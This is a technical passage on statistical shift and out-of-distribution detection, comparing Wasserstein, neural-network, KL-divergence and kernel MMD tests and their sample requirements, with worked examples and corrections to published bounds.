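When there is no shift, the plug-in W1 has a large average and a small spread. The true distance is 0, so the average is the bias, and it is of order n^(−1/d) for two samples of size n in three or more dimensions. The spread is small in every dimension by McDiarmid's inequality, and the same point-by-point argument bounds the standard deviation. With P known, the n successive changes are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most D²/(4n²), so the standard deviation of the estimated distance is at most D/(2√n). With two samples of sizes n and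 m, it is at most (D/2)√(1/n + 1/m).

For a batch of 500 samples from the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube, with P known, the estimated distance has an average of at least 0.24 and a standard deviation of at most 0.022. Quadrupling the batch halves the bound on the standard deviation but lowers the bound on the average by only about 13%.

Calibration measures where the unshifted estimates lie, so the detector doesn't need an upper bound on the bias. It doesn't remove the bias from the estimate. If b is the average estimate under no shift, the ideal calibrated threshold at level δ is at most b + r, and the argument from averages guarantees detection with probability at least 1 − δ when

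W1(P, Q) > b + 2r.

The guarantee therefore still contains a term of order n^(−1/d). *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the permutation test on W1, where the expected distance between a distribution and a sample drawn from it determines how large a shift must be for the test to be guaranteed to detect it.

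A calibrated detector can sometimes detect smaller shifts, because sampling noise also raises the estimate for a shifted batch. But a shift usually raises the estimate by less than its own size. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a drift of 0.1 raised the average estimate by only about 0.03.

In high dimensions, a large shift can lower the estimate. Suppose a machine has 100 sensor channels whose readings are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and a fault freezes every channel at 0.5. In the maximum norm, the frozen distribution is at distance 0.495 from the original distribution P. If P is known, every frozen batch gives exactly this estimate, whatever its size. An unshifted batch of 500 gives at least 0.74 on average, because a new point is usually farther than that from the nearest of 500 random points. Since no estimate exceeds 1, an average of 0.74 puts the calibrated 5% threshold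 above 0.495. The detector therefore never alarms, although 500 identical readings are impossible under P. An alarm on unusually small estimates as well as large ones would catch this fault.

*Statistical optimal transport* attributes the low power of W1 tests to the number of alternatives they cover. A test of the mean detects changes in the mean accurately but misses any shift that leaves the mean unchanged. A W1 test covers every kind of change, so it has little power against any one of them.

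### What detection costs

The limits on estimating W1 don't apply to a detector that uses another statistic. Do Ba, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance*, studied the testing problem directly (earth mover's distance is another name for W1). Their tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 when P = Q and reject with probability at least 2/3 when W1(P, Q) > ε. For a fixed dimension and a domain of side 1, the required number of samples from each unknown distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors, is of order

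- ε^(−2d/3) when both distributions are unknown and d ≥ 6,
- ε^(−d/2) when one is known and d ≥ 4.

They also prove lower bounds with the same exponents, so no other test can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. In every dimension, a test needs at least on the order of ε^(−2) samples. For example, let P put half its mass at each end of an interval of length 1, and let Q be P with mass ε moved from one end to the other. Telling P from Q then means detecting a bias of ε in a coin.

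When both distributions are unknown, the upper bounds left a gap in dimensions 3 to 5, which later work closed. *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* gives the current orders, and the next table shows their values at ε = 0.1.

| Task | Order of samples | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate W1 to within ε | ε^(−d) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Test, both distributions unknown | ε^(−max(2, 2d/3)) | 100 | 2,200 | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
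| Test, P known | ε^(−max(2, d/2)) | 100 | 320 | 10⁵ |

These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the tasks but not for planning sample sizes. For two unknown distributions in ten dimensions, the explicit part of the upper bound from Do Ba and colleagues is (2d/ε)^(2d/3), or 2.2 × 10¹⁵ at ε = 0.1. Part of the difference arises because they measure distance by adding up the coordinate differences, which gives the ten-dimensional cube a diameter of 10.

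All the tests in the table require a bounded domain, though false alarms can be controlled without one. On an unbounded domain, no test can detect every shift of a given size. For example, suppose Q equals P except that it places a probability mass of 1/10,000 at a distance of 10,000 units. The W1 distance is about 1, but a batch of 500 samples has a 95% chance of containing no point from the distant mass.

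### Testing one scale at a time

The tests use the same nested cells as the transport argument. If W1(P, Q) > ε, the cell probabilities of P and Q must differ noticeably at some scale. At cell side 2^(−j) there are k = 2^(dj) cells, and mass that changes cells travels a distance of about 2^(−j). A difference at this scale can account for a distance of ε only if the total difference τ in cell probabilities is about ε · 2^j. The detector therefore tests the cell counts separately at each scale and raises an alarm if any of these tests does.

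With P known, detecting a total difference τ over k cells takes on the order of √k/τ² samples. At side 2^(−j) this is

2^(dj/2) / (ε · 2^j)² = ε^(−2) · 2^(j(d/2−2)).

Below four dimensions, testing is hardest at the scale of the largest cells, and the number of samples needed scales as ε^(−2). Above four, it is hardest at the scale of the smallest useful cells, with side about ε, and the number scales as ε^(−d/2). In four dimensions, all scales are equally hard. *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* proves that a logarithmic factor is then unavoidable for testing against a known distribution, even when densities are bounded.

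Running many tests raises the probability of a false alarm, so the detector has to divide the allowed probability α among the scales. An equal division, which Do Ba and colleagues use, adds logarithmic factors to the sample size. The newer paper gives larger shares to the harder scales and removes these factors in all other dimensions.

### Counting repeats

At the smallest useful scale there are about ε^(−d) cells, far more than the batch has points, so the test can't estimate the probability of each cell. It can still count pairs of points that fall in the same cell. Two independent draws from Q share a cell with probability Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of cell i. If P gives all k cells equal probability, this sum is 1/k under P and at least (1 + τ²)/k under any Q whose total difference from P is τ. A batch of n points has about n²/2 pairs, so repeats begin to appear when n is about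 √k, as in the birthday problem. With far fewer points, both distributions produce batches without repeats, and the test can't tell them apart if the occupied cells are otherwise random.

For example, divide the ten-dimensional cube into 10¹⁰ cells of side 0.1. Let P put equal mass on every cell centre, and let Q put equal mass on a random half of the centres. To turn P into Q, half the mass has to move at least 0.1, so W1(P, Q) is at least 0.05. In a batch of 400,000 points, we expect 8 pairs of points at the same centre under P and 16 under Q. If the detector raises an alarm at 14 or more such pairs, its false-alarm probability is 3.4% and its power is 73%.

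Estimating the distance in this example takes far more data. Every centre missing from a sample of n points is at least 0.1 from the sampled points, so W1(P, Pₙ) ≥ 0.1 · (1 − n/10¹⁰). Reducing this error to 0.05 takes at least 5 billion points.

When P is unknown, repeats alone are weaker evidence, because P may have a few heavy cells that produce many repeats. In the hard case, P and Q share about k^(2/3) heavy cells that hold half the mass, and they differ only on the remaining light cells. With n = k^(2/3) draws from each, the number of matches in heavy cells is of order n and varies by about √n. The light cells change the number of matches by about n²/k, which is as large as this variation only when n^(3/2) reaches k, or n = k^(2/3). If P is known, the test can account for the heavy cells in advance.

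A larger reference sample reduces the number of batch points needed, as Bhattacharya and Valiant showed for discrete distributions. For k = 10¹⁰ cells and a fixed difference, again ignoring constants, the required batch shrinks from 4.6 million points to 1 million when the reference sample grows to 10⁸. It reaches its minimum of 100,000 when the reference sample has 10¹⁰ points.

### Whether the plug-in test attains these rates

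The plug-in W1 test is not guaranteed in general to detect separations as small as the testing rates, because its threshold has to exceed the bias of the estimated distance. *Statistical optimal transport* gives a smaller detectable separation, but for a different test. Ramdas and colleagues warn that W1's slow convergence may make it a poor choice for a multivariate two-sample test.

A better threshold doesn't solve this problem, as the example with 10¹⁰ cells shows. Because Q occupies a random half of the centres, the distinct cells in a batch are equally random under P and Q, and only the repeats differ. We can therefore match a batch from P with a batch from Q so that, on average, they differ in about eight of the 400,000 points. Changing one point moves the estimate by at most 1/400,000, so the average estimates under P and Q differ by no more than about 0.00002. Both estimates are at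 least 0.0999. Counting repeats detects this shift in nearly three batches out of four, but the repeats hardly change the plug-in distance.

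## Neural-network test functions and detectors based on KL divergence

The plug-in W1 test is weak in high dimensions because it searches over every 1-Lipschitz function. Many detectors search a smaller class by training a neural network to give high values on one sample and low values on the other. The network has a vector θ of k parameters, where k is fixed, and each θ defines a test function f_θ.

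### Covering the parameters

Suppose θ lies in a ball of radius K, and let Λ be a Lipschitz constant in the parameters, so that |f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ Λ|θ − θ′| for every input x. If we cover the parameter ball with balls of radius ε/Λ, the functions at their centres are a cover of the whole class to accuracy ε. By the volume bound we used for linear test functions, (3KΛ/ε)^k balls are enough, so

log N(ε, F) ≤ k · log(3KΛ/ε).

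Halving ε adds k log 2 to this entropy, but multiplies the ε^(−d) entropy of the input-Lipschitz class by about 2^d. With K = Λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the class of networks with 10,000 parameters has entropy at most 41,000, whatever the input dimension. The class of 1-Lipschitz functions on the ten-dimensional cube has entropy at least 2.4 billion. In three dimensions, the Lipschitz class has entropy at most 5,550, so the parameter cover is larger there. If the networks are also 1-Lipschitz in the input, both bounds apply and we can use the smaller.

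The constant Λ is the Lipschitz constant in the parameters, which differs from L, the Lipschitz constant in the input. For example, the function f(x) = w · x has Lipschitz constant |w| in x and |x| in w. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out this difference in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* and note that both constants can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Growth in Λ has a limited effect on the bound because only log Λ enters the entropy. At ε = 0.003, raising Λ from 1 to 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) roughly triples the bound.

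For networks with outputs in [0, 1], the single-list argument now gives an explicit sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f_θ has a sample average within t of its true average if

n ≥ (k log(3KΛ/ε) + log(2/δ)) / (2(t − 2ε)²).

A finer list only slightly increases the number of points needed here, so ε should be much smaller than t/4. For t = 0.1, K = Λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the best choice is near ε = 0.003, which requires 3.9 million points for 10,000 parameters and 391 million for a million parameters. Halving t multiplies these numbers by about 4.4 in any input dimension, whereas it multiplies the requirement for W1 by about 1,000 in ten dimensions.

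The guarantee covers every function in the class, including the one training finds. If that function is 1-Lipschitz in the input, its true difference in averages is a lower bound on W1(P, Q). The error bound therefore still holds if training doesn't find the best function, though the detector may miss a shift.

### What a network distance misses

Arora and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real data. They call the IPM over discriminators with k parameters the neural net distance. If the discriminators' outputs lie in [0, 1] and each sample has at least c · k log(Λk/t)/t² points, where c is an unspecified constant, then the plug-in estimate of this distance has error at most t with probability at least 1 − e^(−k).

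By contrast, they show that the W1 distance between two samples from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, with variance 1/d in each coordinate, is at least 1.1 with high probability unless the sample size is exponential in d.

However, a small neural net distance doesn't imply that two distributions are close. If Q puts equal weight on n stored draws from P, and n is large enough for the theorem, every discriminator has nearly the same average under Q as under P, so the neural net distance between P and Q is at most t. Arora and colleagues conclude that a discriminator with limited capacity can't detect a lack of diversity, and that giving it more samples doesn't help.

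A shift detector has the same weakness. Suppose a fault makes a camera replay random frames from a store of 3.9 million independent earlier frames. With probability 95%, no network in the class with 10,000 parameters can show a difference above 0.1, even with an unlimited batch. If P is uniform on a 100-dimensional cube, the W1 distance between P and the distribution of replayed frames is still at least 0.42 in the maximum norm. Counting exact duplicates would catch the fault, since 5,000 replayed frames have a 96% chance of containing one, and independent draws from a continuous distribution never contain any.

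*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a condition under which a network distance is zero only for identical distributions. Linear combinations of the discriminators must be able to approximate every bounded continuous function. This doesn't solve the replay problem, because a distance can be positive and still be smaller than the sampling error. Enlarging the class of discriminators makes more shifts detectable but also raises the sampling error. Kernels and projections can miss shifts too.

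### KL divergence as a maximum over functions

A detector can also train the network to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q and P have densities q and p, then KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(q/p) under Q. It is zero when P = Q and infinite when Q puts mass where P has none. The Donsker–Varadhan formula expresses it without densities:

KL(Q‖P) = sup over T of E_Q T − log E_P e^T,

where T ranges over all functions for which both averages are finite.

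*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof. For a given T, let G be the distribution with density g = p · e^T/Z, where Z = E_P e^T makes the total mass 1. Then E_Q T − log Z is the average of log(g/p) under Q. Subtracting this from KL(Q‖P) leaves the average of log(q/g) under Q, which is KL(Q‖G) and can't be negative. This difference is zero when G = Q, so the best T is log(q/p) plus any constant.

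The first term is an ordinary average, as in an IPM, but the second depends on the exponential of T, so rare points where T is large can dominate it. In the drift from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1.1], KL(Q‖P) is infinite. If we require |T| ≤ M, the best function is −M on [0, 1] and M above 1, and the formula gives −0.8M + M = 0.2M. The estimated divergence therefore depends on the cap M that the user or the network imposes.

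As with total variation, the plug-in estimate of KL divergence fails on continuous data when the test functions are unrestricted. A function can be 0 on the reference sample and arbitrarily large on the batch, so the estimate is infinite even when nothing has shifted.

### A detector that estimates KL divergence

Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, use the Donsker–Varadhan formula to find OOD inputs within a test set. They pass N known ID images and the test images through a pretrained classifier and keep the outputs of its top hidden layer. They then train a small separate network f on these outputs to maximise

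(average of f over the test set) − log(average of e^f over the ID set).

The trained f approximates the log of the density ratio, up to a constant, so unusual test images should receive high values. The default detector flags a test image as OOD if its value exceeds that of every ID image. A variant uses a higher cut-off, log Σ e^f, where the sum is over the ID images. The network is trained from scratch for each test set.

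The paper has no sample-complexity theorem and uses neither a Lipschitz class nor a covering number. Its theorems describe the optimal function on the observed samples. They show that no test point scores below the lowest ID point, and that the highest test score is at least the highest ID score. A third theorem states that the points above the cut-off log Σ e^f have an estimated divergence greater than log N from the ID set. (Two further theorems concern the opposite task of selecting ID points, and one of them assumes that the function class is closed under switching from one member to another at a threshold.)

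The log N theorem follows from the choice of cut-off. The average of f over the flagged points exceeds log Σ e^f, which equals log N plus the log of the average of e^f. This argument, which Garg and colleagues give in their supplementary material, uses no property of the data or of the optimal f, so the theorem also holds for a network that has memorised noise. With N = 30,000, log N is 10.3. Suppose the test set comes from P, and f is 11 on every test point and 0 on every ID point. The detector then flags the whole test set with an estimated divergence of 11, although the true divergence is 0. For the default cut-off, the same reasoning guarantees only that the estimated divergence of the flagged points is positive.

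Garg and colleagues infer from the theorem that more ID data should improve detection. Their experiments support this, though the theorem doesn't. They used WideResNet101, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 51 other image datasets as OOD data. They measured FPR95, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Their default detector had a mean FPR95 of 4%, compared with 18% for ReAct, the best of the 14 other methods. The detector's mean FPR95 rose to 9% with 30,000 ID images, 14% with 10,000, 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 100.

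These test sets favoured a method that processes many images together, because each contained only OOD images from one source. When Garg and colleagues added 3,000 ID images to each test set, the mean FPR95 rose to 10%. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, it rose from 18% to 37%. The method also did much worse with a different classifier, the vision transformer ViT-L-16. The FPR95 figures for that classifier in the supplement average about 33%, though most competing methods accepted nearly all OOD images with it.

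The number of training steps limits how far the network can separate the samples. Garg and colleagues recommend a few hundred updates with batches of 10,000, and warn that the estimate can diverge after a few thousand. The network then starts to flag ID images too. They tune the number of updates and other settings so that the detector flags 5% of ID images. Early stopping probably keeps f in a smaller class than the architecture allows, but nobody has supplied a cover of that class.

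If we need a guarantee on false alarms for a whole batch, we can calibrate the estimated divergence on held-out ID batches, as in the previous section. We retrain the network on each of these batches, with settings fixed in advance.

To flag individual images accurately, a detector needs a learned function that is close to the log density ratio at those images, which an accurate average does not guarantee. Kitazawa (2025), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, derives upper and lower bounds on the error of the learned ratio.

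### The published sample size and its error

Belghazi and colleagues developed the neural estimator that Garg's detector adapts. They use it to estimate mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Mutual information equals the KL divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Their Theorem 3 assumes that |T_θ| ≤ M, that T_θ is Λ-Lipschitz in its k parameters, and that |θ| ≤ K. It states that the estimate is within t of the best value the network class can reach, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

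n ≥ 2M² · (k log(16KΛ√k/t) + 2kM + log(2/δ)) / t².

For a million parameters with M = K = Λ = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log(160,000) ≈ 11.98, so the bracket is about 14 million. Multiplying by 2/t² = 200 gives 2.8 billion samples. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) applies the formula to 10,000 parameters with K = 0.1 and gets 18,756,256 samples.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) showed that the theorem is wrong. The theorem's proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to e^T as if e^T had the same range as T. But e^T ranges from e^(−M) to e^M, so the correct bound depends exponentially on M.

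The proof has another error, which affects even the ordinary average of T. For values between −M and M, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error above t/4 by 2 exp(−nt²/(32M²)). Belghazi and colleagues have 2M² in place of 32M², which makes the required sample 16 times too small. (Arora and colleagues make the same slip, but their unspecified constant absorbs it.)

We can repair the proof with the parameter cover. If T changes by at most ε everywhere, e^T changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so log E_P e^T also changes by at most ε. Replacing T with its nearest neighbour on the list therefore adds an error of at most 4ε, which is ε for each of the two terms under each of the two kinds of average. The published term 2kM is then unnecessary, because it comes from a much finer cover than the proof needs.

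For the functions on the list, the average of T needs Hoeffding's inequality with range 2M. The average of e^T has range e^M − e^(−M) and can be as small as e^(−M), so the logarithm can magnify its error by e^M. With n points in each sample, dividing the remaining error between the two terms in the best way gives

n ≥ (√2 · M + (e^(2M) − 1)/√2)² · (k log(3KΛ/ε) + log(4/δ)) / (t − 4ε)².

The table compares this with the published formula for a million parameters, K = Λ = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using ε = 0.0015.

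| Output bound M | Published formula | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Part of the growth comes from the proof. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, replaces the factor e^(4M) with one of order e^(2M). At M = 10, this lowers the sample requirement to roughly 3 × 10¹⁷.

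The factor e^(2M) itself is unavoidable. Let T be M on a set of probability e^(−2M) under P, and −M everywhere else. The rare set contributes about as much to the average of e^T as all the other points together, so a reference sample that misses it underestimates log E_P e^T by about log 2 ≈ 0.69. For M = 10, the set has probability about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a sample needs about 485 million points to have a good chance of including it. The rare set changes the average of T itself by only 4 × 10⁻⁸.

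These sample sizes exclude the approximation error, the difference between the true KL divergence and the best value within the network class. Belghazi and colleagues assume it is small enough to ignore. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes that a richer class reduces the approximation error but makes the estimation error harder to control. It also cites later work that bounds both errors together for networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters.

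### Why a certified divergence cannot exceed log n

McAllester and Stratos prove that no estimator can avoid needing exponentially many samples if its guarantee is to hold for all distributions. Suppose a method is given Q exactly and n ≥ 2 reference points from P, and returns a number B that, for every P and Q, is at most KL(Q‖P) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for every P and Q, B is at most log n with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

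The proof mixes a little of Q into the reference distribution. Let

P̃ = (1 − 1/n) · P + (1/n) · Q.

The density of P̃ is at least 1/n times that of Q, so KL(Q‖P̃) is at most log n. With probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4, a sample of n points from P̃ contains no point from the Q part. In that case it is distributed exactly like a sample from P. If B exceeded log n with probability above 4δ on samples from P, it would exceed log n with probability above δ on samples from P̃. This would break the guarantee, because the true divergence KL(Q‖P̃) is at most log n.

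For a detector, this means that n reference points can't rule out that one ID input in n looks like the deployment data. With 10,000 reference points, a valid method can normally certify a divergence of at most 9.2, and with a million, at most 13.8. Certifying a divergence of 100 would take e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, points. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for two samples of n points each. The flagged sets in Garg's log N theorem have estimated divergences above log N, so those estimates can't be lower confidence bounds on the true divergence.

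The log n limit still allows detection, because it is well above zero and any certified divergence above zero shows that P and Q differ. A user who only needs to detect a shift can keep M small, since this lowers the estimated divergence of a large shift but leaves the shift detectable.

We can also avoid the cover by splitting the data. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* trains the network on one part of the data and estimates the lower bound on another. The trained T doesn't depend on the held-out points, so we can treat it as a single fixed function, and the k log(3KΛ/ε) term disappears. For M = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a one-sided version of the repaired bound needs about 13,000 held-out points from each distribution, regardless of the number of parameters. The bound for the whole class needed 30 billion with a million parameters.

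If P = Q, the true value of E_Q T − log E_P e^T is at most 0 for every fixed T, by Jensen's inequality. A detector that raises an alarm when the held-out estimate exceeds 0.1 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. In the drift example, if training finds the function that is −1 on [0, 1] and 1 above it, the held-out estimate is close to 0.2. The detector then raises an alarm and certifies a divergence of about 0.1, although the true KL divergence is infinite. If training finds a poor function, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the detector may have low power.

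Garg and colleagues train f on the same test points they score, so this argument doesn't apply to their detector as published. Applying it would require training f on part of the test set and scoring the rest.

### Covers that use the size of the weights

Counting parameters can exaggerate the complexity of a wide network with small weights. A norm-based cover depends on the size of the weight matrices instead. Fu and Fan (2025), in *UniOD*, quote the basic lemma from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017). Consider a linear layer that multiplies inputs of length at most b by a matrix A with d rows and w columns, and let a be the largest allowed sum of the lengths of A's columns. To cover the layer's outputs on a given sample to a root-mean-square accuracy of ε, it is enough to have a list with

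log N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ε²⌉ · log(2dw).

The number of weights, dw, now appears only inside the logarithm, but the entropy grows faster as ε shrinks than it does with the parameter cover. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a = 10, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the norm-based entropy is 145,000, compared with 5.7 million for the parameter cover. At ε = 0.001, the norm-based entropy is 1.5 billion, compared with 10 million for the parameter cover. The norm-based cover is also worse at ε = 0.1 if every column has length 1, because a is then 1,000 and the entropy is 1.5 billion. In a deep network, errors from early layers pass through the later ones, so the bound contains products of the layers' largest stretching factors.

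The outlier detector UniOD applies such a cover. It learns from labelled historical datasets and then looks for outliers in new datasets without retraining. It turns each dataset into several similarity graphs and passes them through graph networks and transformers. In tests on two groups of 15 datasets, where it trained on one group to detect outliers in the other and vice versa, its mean AUROC was 78.9% and 78.5%, compared with 76.0% and 78.5% for the nearest-neighbour method.

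The sample size in Fu and Fan's generalisation theorem is the number of historical datasets, because the rows within a dataset are no longer independent after the graph construction. The theorem bounds the expected loss on a new dataset by the training loss plus several terms, the last of which is

3β · √(log(2/δ)/(2H)),

where β is the largest possible loss and H is the number of historical datasets. With β = 1, δ = 0.05 and H = 15, this term alone is 1.05. The bound is therefore vacuous, since the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 1,660 independent datasets. Fu and Fan also create five random subsamples of each historical dataset for training, but these overlap and don't count as independent datasets.

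The transformer part of the theorem has a more basic problem. The proof covers the set of possible inputs and then uses a transformer's Lipschitz constant in its input to cover the outputs. That constant bounds how much one transformer's output changes with its input, but a cover of the class has to account for how outputs change with the weights. For example, the functions f_w(x) = w, with w between 0 and 1, all have a Lipschitz constant of 0 in x, yet covering the class to accuracy ε takes about 1/(2ε) functions. The proof also applies the matrix lemma to varying inputs, although the lemma covers varying weights on fixed inputs. The transformer term in the bound therefore remains unproved, while the graph-network term relies on a separate lemma that does cover the weights.

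## Smaller test-function classes: kernels, projections and smoothing

Kernels and projections, like networks with a fixed number of parameters, restrict the test functions and so avoid the n^(−1/d) rate of W1. However, some shifts change almost only the averages of the excluded functions, so these methods can miss them.

One example for comparing the methods is a machine with ten binary status channels, which are independent fair coin flips under P. A fault forces the number of ones to be even, so the 512 even patterns are equally likely under Q. Any nine channels are still independent fair coin flips under Q. Turning P into Q requires flipping one channel in half the probability mass, so W1 is 0.5. A detector that tests for an even number of ones needs only five readings. If it raises an alarm when all five are even, it never misses the fault, and its false-alarm probability is 1/32.

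### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − y|²/(2τ²)) is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 when their distance is much larger than the bandwidth τ. A positive definite kernel like this one can be written as an inner product k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y) of feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The test functions are f(x) = w · φ(x) with |w| ≤ 1, and their IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

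Let μ_P be the average of φ under P. The difference in averages for a given w is w · (μ_P − μ_Q), which is largest when w points along μ_P − μ_Q. The MMD is therefore |μ_P − μ_Q|, and multiplying out its square gives

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. The plug-in estimate needs only the kernel values for all pairs of sample points, so we don't have to solve a linear program.

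The MMD between P and its sample Pₙ is the length of μ_{Pₙ} − μ_P, which is the error from estimating μ_P by an average of n independent vectors. Its expected square is (E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′))/n. If k lies between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/n, so the expected error is at most 1/√n regardless of dimension. We don't need a cover because we know the best test function exactly.

The constants vary widely between published bounds. For two samples of n points each and δ = 0.05, the general Theorem 11 of Sriperumbudur and colleagues bounds the error by 21.8/√n, so keeping the error within 0.2 requires 11,841 points per sample. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proves a direct bound of 7.84/√n, which requires 1,538.

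We can reduce this further by tightening two parts of the direct bound. The expected error of the two samples together is at most √(2/n), rather than 4/√n, and changing one point moves its sample's average feature vector by at most √2/n, rather than 2/n. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once then gives a bound of 3.86/√n, so 373 points per sample are enough.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* gives a test threshold for the MMD of √(2/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α))), valid for every P. At 500 points per sample and α = 0.05, this is 0.218. The paper's threshold for an unbiased estimate of MMD² shrinks only as 1/√n. At the same sample size and α it is 0.31, compared with 0.048 for the square of the first threshold. Permutation thresholds also apply to the MMD and are usually lower than either.

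### Comparing MMD with W1

An MMD of 0.2 and a W1 distance of 0.2 describe different shifts. For the Gaussian kernel, |φ(x) − φ(y)| is at most |x − y|/τ, so every test function is 1/τ-Lipschitz and

MMD ≤ W1/τ.

The MMD cannot exceed √2. When the uniform distribution on [0, 1] drifts by 0.1, the MMD is 0.136 for a bandwidth of τ = 0.1, 0.089 for τ = 1 and 0.010 for τ = 10. An estimate with an error of 0.2 can't measure this drift at any of these bandwidths. With τ = 1, reducing the guaranteed error to half the MMD takes about 7,600 points per sample.

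The inequality is still useful in one direction, because a certified MMD of s implies a W1 distance of at least τs. A small MMD implies nothing similar. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an example with two d-dimensional Gaussians that have variance 2 in every coordinate and means that differ by 1 in every coordinate. For τ = 1, the MMD is

5^(−d/4) · √(2 − 2e^(−d/10)).

The W1 distance is √d, so it grows from 1 to 3.16 as the dimension d rises from 1 to 10, while the MMD falls from 0.29 to 0.020.

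### Shifts with a tiny MMD

With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the MMD depends only on means, variances and covariances, so it cannot detect a shift that leaves these unchanged. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only when P = Q. But *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that, under conditions on the kernel, there are distinct distributions that differ at high frequencies and have an MMD below any given positive number.

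For a kernel that depends only on x − y, MMD² is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the Fourier components of P and Q. The Gaussian kernel's weight at frequency w falls as exp(−τ²w²/2), so rapid variations contribute almost nothing. The parity fault is an extreme case, because changing any one channel turns a possible pattern into an impossible one. Its squared MMD is

((1 − e^(−1/(2τ²)))/2)¹⁰.

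The next table gives its square root and the number of points per sample at which the squared MMD equals one standard deviation of its unbiased estimate when there is no shift.

| Bandwidth τ | MMD of the parity fault | Points per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 (median distance between patterns) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 0.00029 | 3.2 million |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 94 |

At τ = 0.3, the kernel is below 0.004 for any two different patterns, so the MMD depends mostly on exact repeats. This works well with 1,024 possible patterns. With continuous data in many dimensions, such a small bandwidth would make nearly all kernel values zero.

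No choice of kernel removes the problem. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* considers a Q that draws n points at random from a pool of n² independent draws from P. If the n points contain no repeats, they have the same distribution as n draws from P. The paper puts the probability of no repeats above 63%, but the birthday calculation gives e^(−1/2), or about 61%, for large n. A test at level 0.05 therefore has a power of at most about 42%, averaged over possible pools, whatever statistic it uses.

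### Power in high dimensions

MMD tests can lose power as the dimension grows, even though the MMD error bound doesn't contain the dimension, because the MMD of the shift may shrink while the estimation error stays the same. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that inferring equal performance in any dimension from the bound confuses estimating the MMD with testing whether it is zero.

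They also show that simulations can produce almost any trend, depending on how the shift changes with dimension. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same Gaussian with a different mean. If the mean of Q is (1, 1, …, 1), the KL divergence is d/2, so the problem becomes easier as d grows. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* used this shift in one experiment, and power fell only slowly with dimension. If the mean is (1, 0, …, 0), the KL divergence stays at 1/2. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence constant to make the comparison fair. When they did this in simulations with shifts in mean or variance, the power of MMD tests fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

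They explain the loss by the size of the MMD. For a shift of length |Δ| between Gaussians with unit variances,

MMD² ≈ |Δ|² / (τ²(1 + 2/τ²)^(d/2+1)).

With |Δ| = 1 and τ fixed at 1, this is 0.0014 in ten dimensions and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ in 100. The common median heuristic instead sets τ to the median distance between points, which grows like √d, and MMD² then falls only like 1/d.

This explanation is incomplete because the noise shrinks too. When τ is large, MMD² is approximately proportional to the squared distance between the two sample means. With no shift, that squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n, and the shift adds |Δ|². The MMD divides both by the same power of τ, so the bandwidth cancels out. For |Δ| = 1, a normal approximation gives 80% power at level 0.05 with about 80 points per sample in 100 dimensions and 710 in 10,000. If we knew the direction of the shift, 13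 points per sample would be enough in any dimension.

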